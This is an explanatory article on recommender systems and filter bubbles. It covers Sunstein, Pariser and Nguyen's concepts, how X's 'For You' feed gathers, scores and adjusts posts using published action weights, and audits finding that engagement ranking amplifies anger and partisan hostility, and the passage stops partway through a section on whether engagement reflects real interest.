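# Recommender systems, filter bubbles and epistemic security: how ranked feeds affect belief and how they might be aligned

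## Recommender systems, filter bubbles and the terms used to study them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. Recommender systems select much of what people see on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, as well as films on Netflix, products on Amazon and stories in news apps. Unlike a search engine, a recommender does not need a query. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that this matters especially for news, because nobody can search for an event they have not yet heard of. They trace modern systems to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s. Most recommenders still work by finding patterns across users, such as which items are liked by the same people.

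Many people now get their news through recommender systems, so researchers have asked whether these systems change what people believe, and whether a society can still settle its common questions when its members all receive different selections. The terms used in this debate came from several writers with different concerns, but people often use them interchangeably.

### From chronological to ranked feeds

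The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, describes three ways a post can reach a reader. In the subscription model, users see posts from the accounts they follow. In the network model, users can also reshare posts, so a post can spread well beyond its author's followers. In the algorithmic model, the system shows users the posts it predicts they will engage with, whoever wrote them. Engagement here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

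Platforms mix these models, but over two decades they have moved from subscription to networks and then towards algorithms. In the 2000s neither Facebook nor Twitter let users reshare a post. Twitter then ran almost purely as a network until 2016, when it introduced a ranked feed. Its earlier feed was roughly what people mean by a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictive ranking. Researchers often use such a feed as the baseline for judging a ranked one.

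Ranking matters even when the system neither adds nor removes posts, because few people read to the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order largely determined which posts they saw.

The pool itself has since changed. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the US government's antitrust case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* holds that the wall between social networking and social media "has since broken down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Key Excerpts*, quotes the judge comparing the old Facebook, a stock of updates from friends, with today's scroll through AI-recommended content. Americans now spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram on friends' content, according to court findings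 reported by SpaceDaily. The classic writing on filter bubbles predates this change, and some of it describes a product that hardly exists any more.

### Sunstein, Pariser and Nguyen

The worry is older than ranked feeds. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about readers who would do the filtering themselves, drawing on Nicholas Negroponte's idea of the "Daily Me", a news package whose every component the reader has picked in advance. In an essay of the same year, *Democracy and the Internet*, he argued that free expression in a mixed society requires more than the absence of censorship, because people should also come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should share some common experiences. Newspapers and broadcasters had supplied both. Someone who buys the city paper for the sport may notice a story about Germany, and thousands of neighbours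 have seen the same front page.

Sunstein connected this to group polarization, a finding from social psychology that like-minded people tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned after discussion. One main explanation is that a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear more of them. The other is that people want the group to think well of them, so they adjust their position once they learn where the others stand. In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the book, he also argued that encountering the views of others is enough to have this effect, even without discussion. This extends a result about people talking in groups to people reading alone, and much of the later argument about feeds depends on that extension.

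Sunstein was less pessimistic than his reputation suggests. He noted that like-minded enclaves had helped the antislavery and civil rights movements grow, and that a society can have a wider range of ideas even when many individuals encounter few of them. His concern was with groups almost completely insulated from other views.

*The Filter Bubble* (2011), by Eli Pariser, described a shift from readers choosing their own information to software choosing it for them. Pariser dated the change to December 4, 2009, when Google began to personalise search results for everyone, using 57 signals such as location, browser and past searches. He used the term "filter bubble" for the unique set of information that such prediction selects for each person. He conceded that people had always preferred media that appealed to them, but said the filter bubble was new in three ways. Each person is alone in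 it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. It is invisible, because Google does not tell users what it has inferred about them. And people do not choose to enter it, whereas viewers choose to turn on Fox News.

Pariser's evidence was mostly anecdote. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, he asked two friends to search for "BP", and one got news of the spill while the other got investment information. The example shows that results differed, but it is weak evidence about politics, because both friends were left-leaning, educated women from the same part of the country. His other well-known example is that his conservative friends vanished from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on their links less often than on those of his progressive friends. If so, his own clicks were part of the cause. Social scientists call people's tendency to choose information that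 fits their views selective exposure, and researchers have been trying to separate it from the effects of the software ever since. Sunstein continued to stress choice. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, he blamed freedom of choice for self-sorting and declined to say that people had become more isolated from diversity than before.

Both writers focus on a shortage of contrary material. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, argues that this overlooks a different and perhaps worse condition, the echo chamber. He defines an epistemic bubble as a network that covers the world inadequately because it leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. His example is a circle of friends who are all professors of aesthetics. You would learn all about new opera from them, but you might not learn that the country was sliding into fascism. Bubbles also inflate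 confidence. If I trust people because they agree with me, their agreement is weak evidence that I am right, but I am liable to count it as independent confirmation. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble created by algorithmic personalisation, which narrows the range of information a person sees.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large disparity in trust between members and outsiders and requires members to share core beliefs, including reasons for that disparity. He builds on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who taught listeners to regard the mainstream media as corrupt. Members may hear outsiders every day but distrust them. Their leaders often predict what outsiders will say, so hearing the criticism confirms the leaders' foresight.

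Exposure to missing facts can break up an epistemic bubble, but it may do nothing to an echo chamber or even strengthen it. Nguyen objects to studies that conclude echo chambers are a myth because people visit news sites across the political spectrum, since such data are evidence only against bubbles. Echo chambers in his sense are much harder to measure because browsing logs do not record whom people trust.

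Most researchers have not adopted his usage. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 studies, found the two terms used interchangeably, and used "echo chamber" for both. They attribute much of the field's disagreement to differences in how studies measure echo chambers. A claim about echo chambers may therefore be based on data about who follows whom, a survey of news habits or a measure of distrust. He and Fan (2025), in *Emotion as a cross-layer mechanism in filter bubbles*, draw a different distinction, between algorithmic curation and people's active choice of like-minded company.

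### Four claims that need separate evidence

Popular accounts of the filter bubble treat four claims as one, even though any of them can be true while the next is false: feeds select certain kinds of content, feeds narrow what people see, what people see changes what they believe, and those changes damage a society's ability to reason.

To show selection, a researcher must compare a ranked feed with what the same user would have received without the ranking. Pariser made an early claim of selection in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*. He argued that people happily click "like" when a friend has run a marathon but find it hard to do so when the war in Afghanistan enters its tenth year, so a feed that spreads posts by likes will favour the marathon. His example concerns subject and tone. A system could select for these, for example by favouring angry posts,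 and still draw posts from every political camp.

Whether a feed counts as narrow also depends on the baseline. It may look narrow beside a good newspaper and broad beside what the same person would pick unaided. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) separates two senses of narrowing, one about how broadly each person consumes and the other about how much people differ from one another. If a system shows everybody the same varied set of popular videos, each person's consumption stays broad but the differences between people disappear. Pariser feared the opposite, separate universes in which people have too little in common. When researchers do find narrowing, the algorithm is only one possible cause, since He and Fan count it as one of three filters, alongside a person's own taste for agreeable information and a circle of similar friends.

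Evidence that people were exposed to content does not show that it changed their beliefs, because readers skip, discount and argue with what they see. Researchers also need to specify which outcome they mean, since factual knowledge, opinions on policy, trust in the news and dislike of opponents can change independently. A study that changes what people see and then measures one of these outcomes tests the effect on that outcome only.

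Whether any of this harms society depends partly on what one thinks democracy is for. In *Information Cocoons*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel explains that Sunstein sees democracy as making people reach collective decisions through public debate, where they have to persuade one another, as well as adding up their private preferences. Someone who thinks democracy only adds up preferences has less reason to mind fragmentation. Philosophers also dispute whether these structures are bad in themselves. Jennifer Lackey holds that the structure of an echo chamber is neutral and that the problem has another source, while *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that all bubbles and echo chambers are intrinsically problematic and that anyone inside one should try to get out. Research on epistemic security looks at society as a whole and asks how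 well it protects the ways it produces, spreads, judges and uses reliable information.

### Measuring hostility and preference

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. It differs from disagreement, since two people can hold similar views on taxation and still detest each other's party. Sunstein (2017), in *A prison of our own design*, uses the term "partyism" for a visceral dislike of the other side. In the surveys he cites, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said in 1960 that they would be displeased if their child married outside the party. By 2010 the figures were 49% and 33%. He calls it reckless to hold social media and the internet responsible for this rise, though he has little doubt that a fragmented media market contributed. Twitter did not introduce a ranked feed until 2016, which supports his caution.

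Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A respondent who gives 75 to her own party and 25 to the other has a gap of 50 points. The gap can shrink because she warms to her opponents or because she cools toward her own side, so it helps to see both ratings. The thermometer measures reported feelings, which may not show in how people behave.

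What users want can also be measured in different ways. A revealed preference is what a user's behaviour suggests they want, while a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. YouTube relies on revealed preference when it ranks videos by how long it expects the user to watch. Netflix at first recommended films that it expected the user to rate highly on a scale of one to five, which comes closer to stated preference. The two preferences differ when someone watches a video to the end and later wishes they had not.

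Many proposals for better feeds aim to serve a user's reflective preference, which is what the user would endorse after thinking it over. Nobody can observe this directly, and survey answers only approximate it. Stray and colleagues raise the hard case of a person with an eating disorder who asks to see dieting videos. The person's clicks may match the request, but it is still doubtful that the system should comply. The system can also cause preference shift, a change in what a user wants because of what it has shown them. The user's later clicks are then partly a result of the feed, so they are poor evidence that it has served the user well.

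### Audits, experiments and effect sizes

An audit records what a system shows to real or simulated accounts. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers script the accounts to follow certain people or watch certain videos, then log the recommendations. Because the researchers control the accounts' behaviour, they can see how the system responds to it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) notes that sock-puppet audits cannot observe what happens to users. Scripted accounts have no opinions to change, so these audits can provide evidence about selection and narrowing but not about effects on belief.

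Comparing people who use recommendations heavily with people who do not raises a different problem, because the two groups differed to begin with. A randomised experiment avoids this by assigning people to feeds at random. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in everything except the feed, so a later difference in attitudes can be attributed to the feed. Platforms run such experiments, called A/B tests, on their own products, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* observes that they rarely publish them.

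Experiments can also miss real effects of ranking on belief. They typically change some users' feeds for several weeks, while friends, politicians and news outlets keep posting for the audience that the ordinary ranking gives them. Such an experiment could find no effect if ranking affects belief mainly by changing what others post, or mainly over many years.

Experiments use different attitude scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (s.d.). The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one s.d. of the average. Suppose the thermometer gap averages 50 points in a control group, with an s.d. of 30, and 47 points in a group with a different feed. The effect is (47 − 50) / 30 = −0.1 s.d.

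That effect is small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person with the new feed will have the smaller gap about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is also hard to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of finding a true effect), a simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 people in each group, so a study of two hundred people that reports no effect is weak evidence against one this size. The average also doesn't show how many people moved, since a 3-point drop could mean that everyone shifted by 3 points, or that one person in ten shifted by 30 and the rest stayed where they were.

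## How a feed is ranked

Most large platforms rank posts by predicting what a user will do with each one and adding up the predictions. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) describes the core of most social feeds as a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, and believes the same holds for YouTube, Netflix and Amazon. One of the predictions that order a Facebook feed is how long the user will spend looking at a post, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

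The best documented case is X, formerly Twitter. It published part of its ranking code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk promised on January 10, 2026 to release the code of a rebuilt system and update it every four weeks, and X published the code on January 20. Large updates followed on May 15 and August 13. The code produces the "For You" feed, which users see by default.

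### Gathering and filtering candidates

When a user opens X, the system looks up the user's recent engagement and the accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources, according to the guide that X (2026) published with the May code. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Another, called Phoenix, searches the platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

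Running a large model on every post on X would take far too long, so Phoenix searches with a faster method. One neural network turns the user's characteristics and history into a list of numbers. Another turns each post into a list of the same length. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts and anything the user has already seen. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, posts containing muted words, and paid content the user cannot open. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one person's AI-assisted reading of the August code, estimates the pool at a few thousand posts. X picks 50 of them and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any that fail a later safety check.

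### Predicting what the user will do

Phoenix also does the ranking, with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that the AI company xAI had released openly. The transformer takes the user's history and the candidate posts and estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each post. The May guide lists fifteen actions. Eleven show interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", reporting it, muting its author and blocking its author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

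These predictions mostly extrapolate from past engagement. Cunningham writes that the best predictors are often how much this user has engaged with similar posts and how much other users have engaged with this one. More complicated models help most when there is little history.

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is a model input that somebody decided to compute, such as how often the user has liked this author before. The older Twitter system had hundreds of them, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The new transformer learns directly from the sequence of past engagement. But the claim covers only the prediction of relevance. Engineers still decide which actions count, how much each counts, and which rules adjust the result.

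The transformer also scores each post independently of the other candidates in the batch, so X can store the score. Someone who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed drawn from the same scored pool.

### Turning predictions into a score

The system combines the predictions with one formula:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over every predicted action. A weight here is a number that engineers assign to an action. The numbers a neural network learns in training are also called weights, which causes confusion when people ask whether X has published "the weights".

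In 2023, Twitter published a set of weights that its recommendation algorithm assigned to user actions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Tweet Hunter, which sells tools for posting on X, lists more weights, including the penalties. The fullest list for August 2026 is in Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), and the figures in Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) agree with it.

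| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | none listed |
| Follow the author | none listed | 4 |
| Copy the link to share it | none listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 |
| Block the author | see above | −31.2 |
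| Report | −369 | −234 |

The figures in the 2023 column are somewhat uncertain. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* lists a reply as worth 27 retweets, double the later figure. The higher figure may come from an earlier version of the file, since Landian News reports that Twitter replaced the original weights. *Engagement Weight Calculator* adds that the numbers come from a separate repository, that the defaults in the main code were zero, and that nobody outside Twitter has confirmed which values the live system used.

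With that caveat, the 2023 weights show how the formula behaves. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photograph and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. If only those two actions count, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.12. The same user has a 2% chance of liking a provocative opinion and a 3% chance of replying to it. The opinion scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.03, or about 0.42, so it ranks above the photograph even though the user is only a fifth as likely to like it. The formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one, so a post that people argue with can rank above a post they enjoy.

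With the August 2026 weights, the opinion still ranks above the photograph, by 0.16 to 0.075. But if the model also predicts a 0.2% chance of a "not interested" click for the opinion, and none for the photograph, that lowers the opinion's score by 43.2 × 0.002, or 0.086, putting it just below the photograph. How far ranking favours provocative posts therefore depends on how often they draw "not interested" clicks as well as replies.

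The formula multiplies the weight for a report by the probability that this particular viewer will report the post, and does not count reports already made. In August, many readers divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that a single report cancels 468 likes. Antipov reports that X's engineers added a note the next day to correct this. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. Organised groups also cannot bury a post simply by opening it from a shared link and reporting it, because X counts a negative reaction for ranking only when the post appeared in the person's home feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reporting could still have effects through moderation or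 other systems outside the formula.

X changes the weights often, so an experiment on its feed tests the formula in use at the time. Mick, a creator who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72. The penalty had risen four times since August, but it had fallen relative to a like, from about 86 likes to 79, and only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, the ranking will ignore predicted replies to a post labelled as reply bait, but the last switch is missing from the public code, so he could not confirm that the rule was live.

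### Adjustments after the sum

Several rules then modify the scores. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the system compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the scores of all other posts.

Another rule stops one account from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of the author's posts already placed. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

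X also favours conversation between people who follow each other. For an original post by a mutual contact, the weight on a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20. In the earlier example under the August weights, if the photograph comes from a mutual contact and the provocative opinion from a stranger, the photograph's score rises from 0.075 to 0.15 and the opinion's falls from 0.16 to 0.12. The photograph then ranks higher, although the predictions of what the user will do are unchanged.

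X also gives new authors some help. In the August code, it could lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, if the post had fewer than 1,000 views. By December the limit was 50,000 followers, according to Mick. A further step weighs score against variety so that the feed does not fill with near-identical posts. This step concerns variety of content in general, and its descriptions don't suggest that it balances political viewpoints. The advertising system may then move posts again so that advertisements appear only beside material that advertisers will accept.

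The safety check comes after ranking and is stricter for strangers' posts. X tolerates more false alarms from a spam detector when recommending a stranger's post than when showing users a post from an account they follow. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else. Antipov thinks this explains a common complaint from authors, that regular readers still react to their posts but views from new readers suddenly stop.

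### What the published code leaves out

NYU CSMaP criticized the 2023 release for omitting or abstracting key parameters, features and model weights, and for including no data. The May 2026 release had similar gaps. It gave the formula without the numbers, and the trained model it included was a two-layer miniature, though outsiders could run it.

The August release included the action weights and the code X uses to train Phoenix. The published code was 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to the TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company, but X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for this instead of its users' records.

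This is a serious gap. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that data matters much more than code here, because a model learns its patterns from user behaviour. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Someone with the August code can work out how a given set of probabilities becomes a ranking, as in the example above, but not what probabilities X would assign to a real post for a real user. They therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether the feed favours one kind of politics.

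Outsiders also cannot tell whether X runs the code it publishes. Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third-party reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Researchers still need audits and experiments to learn what X's users see.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Cunningham argues that platforms care about engagement mainly as a means to retention, or whether users keep coming back. Companies usually measure retention by the number of people who use the service each day. In the company experiments he summarises, users with engagement-ranked feeds typically had 1% to 9% higher long-run daily use than users with chronological feeds, and spent 10% to 99% more time on the platform. He expects the full difference to be larger because of network effects, since people have less reason to stay when their friends leave.

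Two of these experiments have public figures. In 2020 Meta moved some users to a chronological feed for three months, and their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still declining, and engagement was down by about 20%. The 2018 feed was not purely chronological, since Facebook kept its diversity and safety rules. The public figures don't include the effect on daily use in either experiment. They are good evidence that ranking increases time spent, but the claim about long-run retention rests more on Cunningham's account of mostly unpublished company results. That account is plausible, given how many companies have adopted engagement ranking and kept it.

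Even platforms that aim for retention do not rank by it directly, because nobody can observe what one post contributes to it. A like arrives within seconds and belongs to a particular post, so a platform can collect billions of examples and train a model on them. A user who is still there in six months has seen thousands of posts, and only an experiment can show which kinds of post made a difference. Cunningham adds that companies often set their teams short-term engagement targets because engagement is easier to measure.

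The two goals can conflict, and when they do, Cunningham expects companies to choose retention. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos to maximise watch time instead of clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Facebook lowered the rank of headlines that withhold or exaggerate information, which attract clicks but disappoint readers. Such changes increased retention in most of its experiments.

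Some engineers also defend engagement ranking on principle. They treat engagement as revealed preference and think it would be paternalistic for a company to substitute its own judgement of quality. The retention results give this view some support, since users could have used the service less if they disliked their ranked feeds, but they used it more. However, retention is itself only a revealed preference, and platforms that have asked users directly what they want to see have had mixed results.

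## What engagement ranking shows more of

Researchers study what ranking favours by collecting users' feeds and comparing them with a baseline, usually a chronological feed. Ranking amplifies a kind of post when the ranked feed shows more of it than the baseline does. Two audits compared feeds this way with real users, one on Twitter in 2023 and one in 2024, after the platform was renamed X. In both, researchers also asked users what they wanted to see or what they valued.

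### Anger and hostility on Twitter in 2023

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the page while it recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the study ended with 1,730 pairs of feeds.

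For each tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also placed it between far left and far right, and said whether a left-leaning author was attacking the right or a right-leaning author was attacking the left. They also said whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

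In the ranked feeds, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feeds. These percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Across all tweets, ranking raised the anger expressed by 0.47 s.d. and the hostility by 0.24 s.d. Readers felt angrier (0.27 s.d.) and felt worse about the other side (0.17 s.d.), but also felt a little happier (0.12 s.d.). The researchers had predicted that ranked feeds would make people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the ranking changes that bring users back, but readers reported more of all four emotions measured.

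The standard deviation here measures how much average feeds differ between users, so these figures cannot be compared with effects on people's attitudes. The tables in a preprint of the same study, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), show that hostile tweets rose from 8.5% to 11.6% of all tweets, or about one more in every 32. The average reaction to the other side fell from −0.11 to −0.15 on a five-point scale where zero means no change. Participants gave these answers straight after reading each tweet, so the study cannot show whether any change in attitude lasted.

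Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 s.d.) but rated the political ones lower (−0.18 s.d.). The abstract's statement that users do not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selects is easy to misread as meaning that they didn't want them. Users wanted most of those tweets, which averaged 0.47 on a scale from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", against 0.52 for the political tweets in the chronological feed.

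The participants were crowd workers. About three quarters leaned left and over half were under 35, but ranking increased partisanship, hostility and bad feeling toward the other side among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets. Its labels showed the same increases in anger and hostility, so the result does not depend on participants' partisan readings of the tweets.

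### Re-ordering the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to see tweets like it. They broke ties at random and kept the top ten. In a variant, they also subtracted half a point from any hostile tweet. Since the original scores differ by whole points, this penalty only breaks ties.

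| Difference from the chronological feed, in s.d. | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry author | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisan tweet | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility toward the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Angry reader | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happy reader | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

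Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and hostility but raised the share of like-minded content. Of the three main feeds, the stated-preference feed had the largest share of political tweets from the user's own side and the smallest from the other side. Hostility fell almost entirely because users had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side still made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking and 17% with the penalty. The penalised feed matched users' stated preferences just as well and avoided the rise in like-minded content.

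This was an exploratory analysis of about twenty tweets per person, around half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform could choose from thousands, and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. There is also conflicting evidence from Facebook, where Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to a user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that people favour their own political side more deliberately, so asking users to think before they choose would not remove this bias.

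### Values and replies on X in 2024

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users what they care about in life rather than what they want to see. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, during the US presidential campaign, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their "For You" feeds and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the "For You" feed.

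They used rank correlation to compare the results with users' own values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking favours the 19 values in the same order as the user does, −1 that the order is reversed, and 0 that the two orders are unrelated.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
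| What users thought it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched their values less. The correlation between amplification and value match was −0.15 overall, which is weak. A second study by the same team found −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The result is therefore fairly solid for Democrats, but for Republicans it is close to zero and changes sign.

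X's ranking most favored posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society. It disfavored posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. These estimates appear to cover the whole sample rather than each user separately. If so, a user's feed can appear misaligned with their values simply because X promotes posts about tradition to everyone and that user gives tradition a low priority. The gap between the parties could then arise without X learning anything about what angers a particular Democrat.

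Epstein and colleagues propose a more personal mechanism. People like and repost what fits their values but often reply to what they object to. Twitter's published 2023 weights gave a predicted reply, friendly or angry, the same weight as 27 predicted likes. A Democrat who argues with a post would therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and so on.

The direct evidence for this loop is limited. The researchers recorded engagement for 24 hours and could analyse 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Correlations of −0.07 and 0.06 from so few replies only weakly support a difference between the parties, and the researchers call for a causal test. They also found that the posts attracting the most engagement across X were closer to Republicans' values, so a system that learns from all users could suit Republicans better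 regardless of what Democrats reply to. Epstein told 404 Media that the cause might be the supply of right-wing content or a difference in how partisans react, but declined to speculate further (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, matched the values of users in both parties.

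Better support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post that 404 Media quotes. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts written to provoke, and that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. He said that in July 2026 X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's August weights show an increase from 5 to 20 for mutual contacts, so he may have meant 15 points rather than a factor of 15. His post does not explain how X measured ragebait, so his figure for the reduction is less credible than his account of the cause, in which he admitted a fault in a product he had run.

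The audit took place almost two years before this change, so its correlations may not describe the current feed. Some of the same researchers have since tested feeds re-ranked by values that users choose (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*).

### Amplified compared with what?

A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so it is not neutral. Suppose a user follows a newspaper that posts forty times a day and a friend who posts once. The friend supplies one post in 41, or 2.4% of the chronological feed. If a ranked feed shows five of the newspaper's posts and the friend's one, the friend's share is 17%. Ranking has amplified the friend sevenfold compared with the chronological feed, but cut the friend's share by two thirds compared with a feed that gives each account equal space.

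Milli and colleagues found that news outlets were much more prominent in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, probably because the outlets post so much. The ranked feeds also contained only about half as many links. Nature Asia reports that an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also found that X's ranking demoted traditional news outlets. This could be seen as a bias against news or a correction for heavy posting, depending on how much space one thinks a frequent poster should get.

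Milli and colleagues found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed, but only that feed included strangers' tweets. Some of the extra hostility may therefore come from those tweets and not from how Twitter ordered tweets from followed accounts. Epstein and colleagues avoid this problem by studying only posts from followed accounts, so they can't measure what X amplifies among strangers' posts.

Past ranking also affects the chronological feed used as the baseline. Users find accounts to follow in their ranked feeds, and people may learn to write the kind of posts that ranking promotes. Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds will therefore understate the influence of ranking.

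Whether ranking seems to narrow what people see also depends on the baseline. In the 2023 audit, 11% of political tweets in the chronological feeds came from the other side, compared with 16% in the ranked feeds, while the share from the user's own side barely changed, from 48% to 50%. Twitter's ranking therefore showed people proportionally more from the other side than the chronological feed did, but the same 16% would look very low compared with a feed that gave both sides equal space.

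The chronological feed is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to turn ranking off, since X offers it as an alternative, but it is a poor standard for how much hostility a feed ought to contain. The stated-preference feed is more useful for judging whether ranking gives people what they want, and Twitter's ranking showed more anger and hostility than that feed did.

### Whether engagement reflects real interest

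A defender of engagement ranking could accept all these findings and reply that people want the angry posts. Milli and colleagues take this possibility seriously. Users can choose which accounts to follow but not which of an account's posts to receive, and ranking may pick the posts they want. Economists have also tended to trust behaviour over survey answers, which may not predict what people do or may reflect what they think they ought to say.

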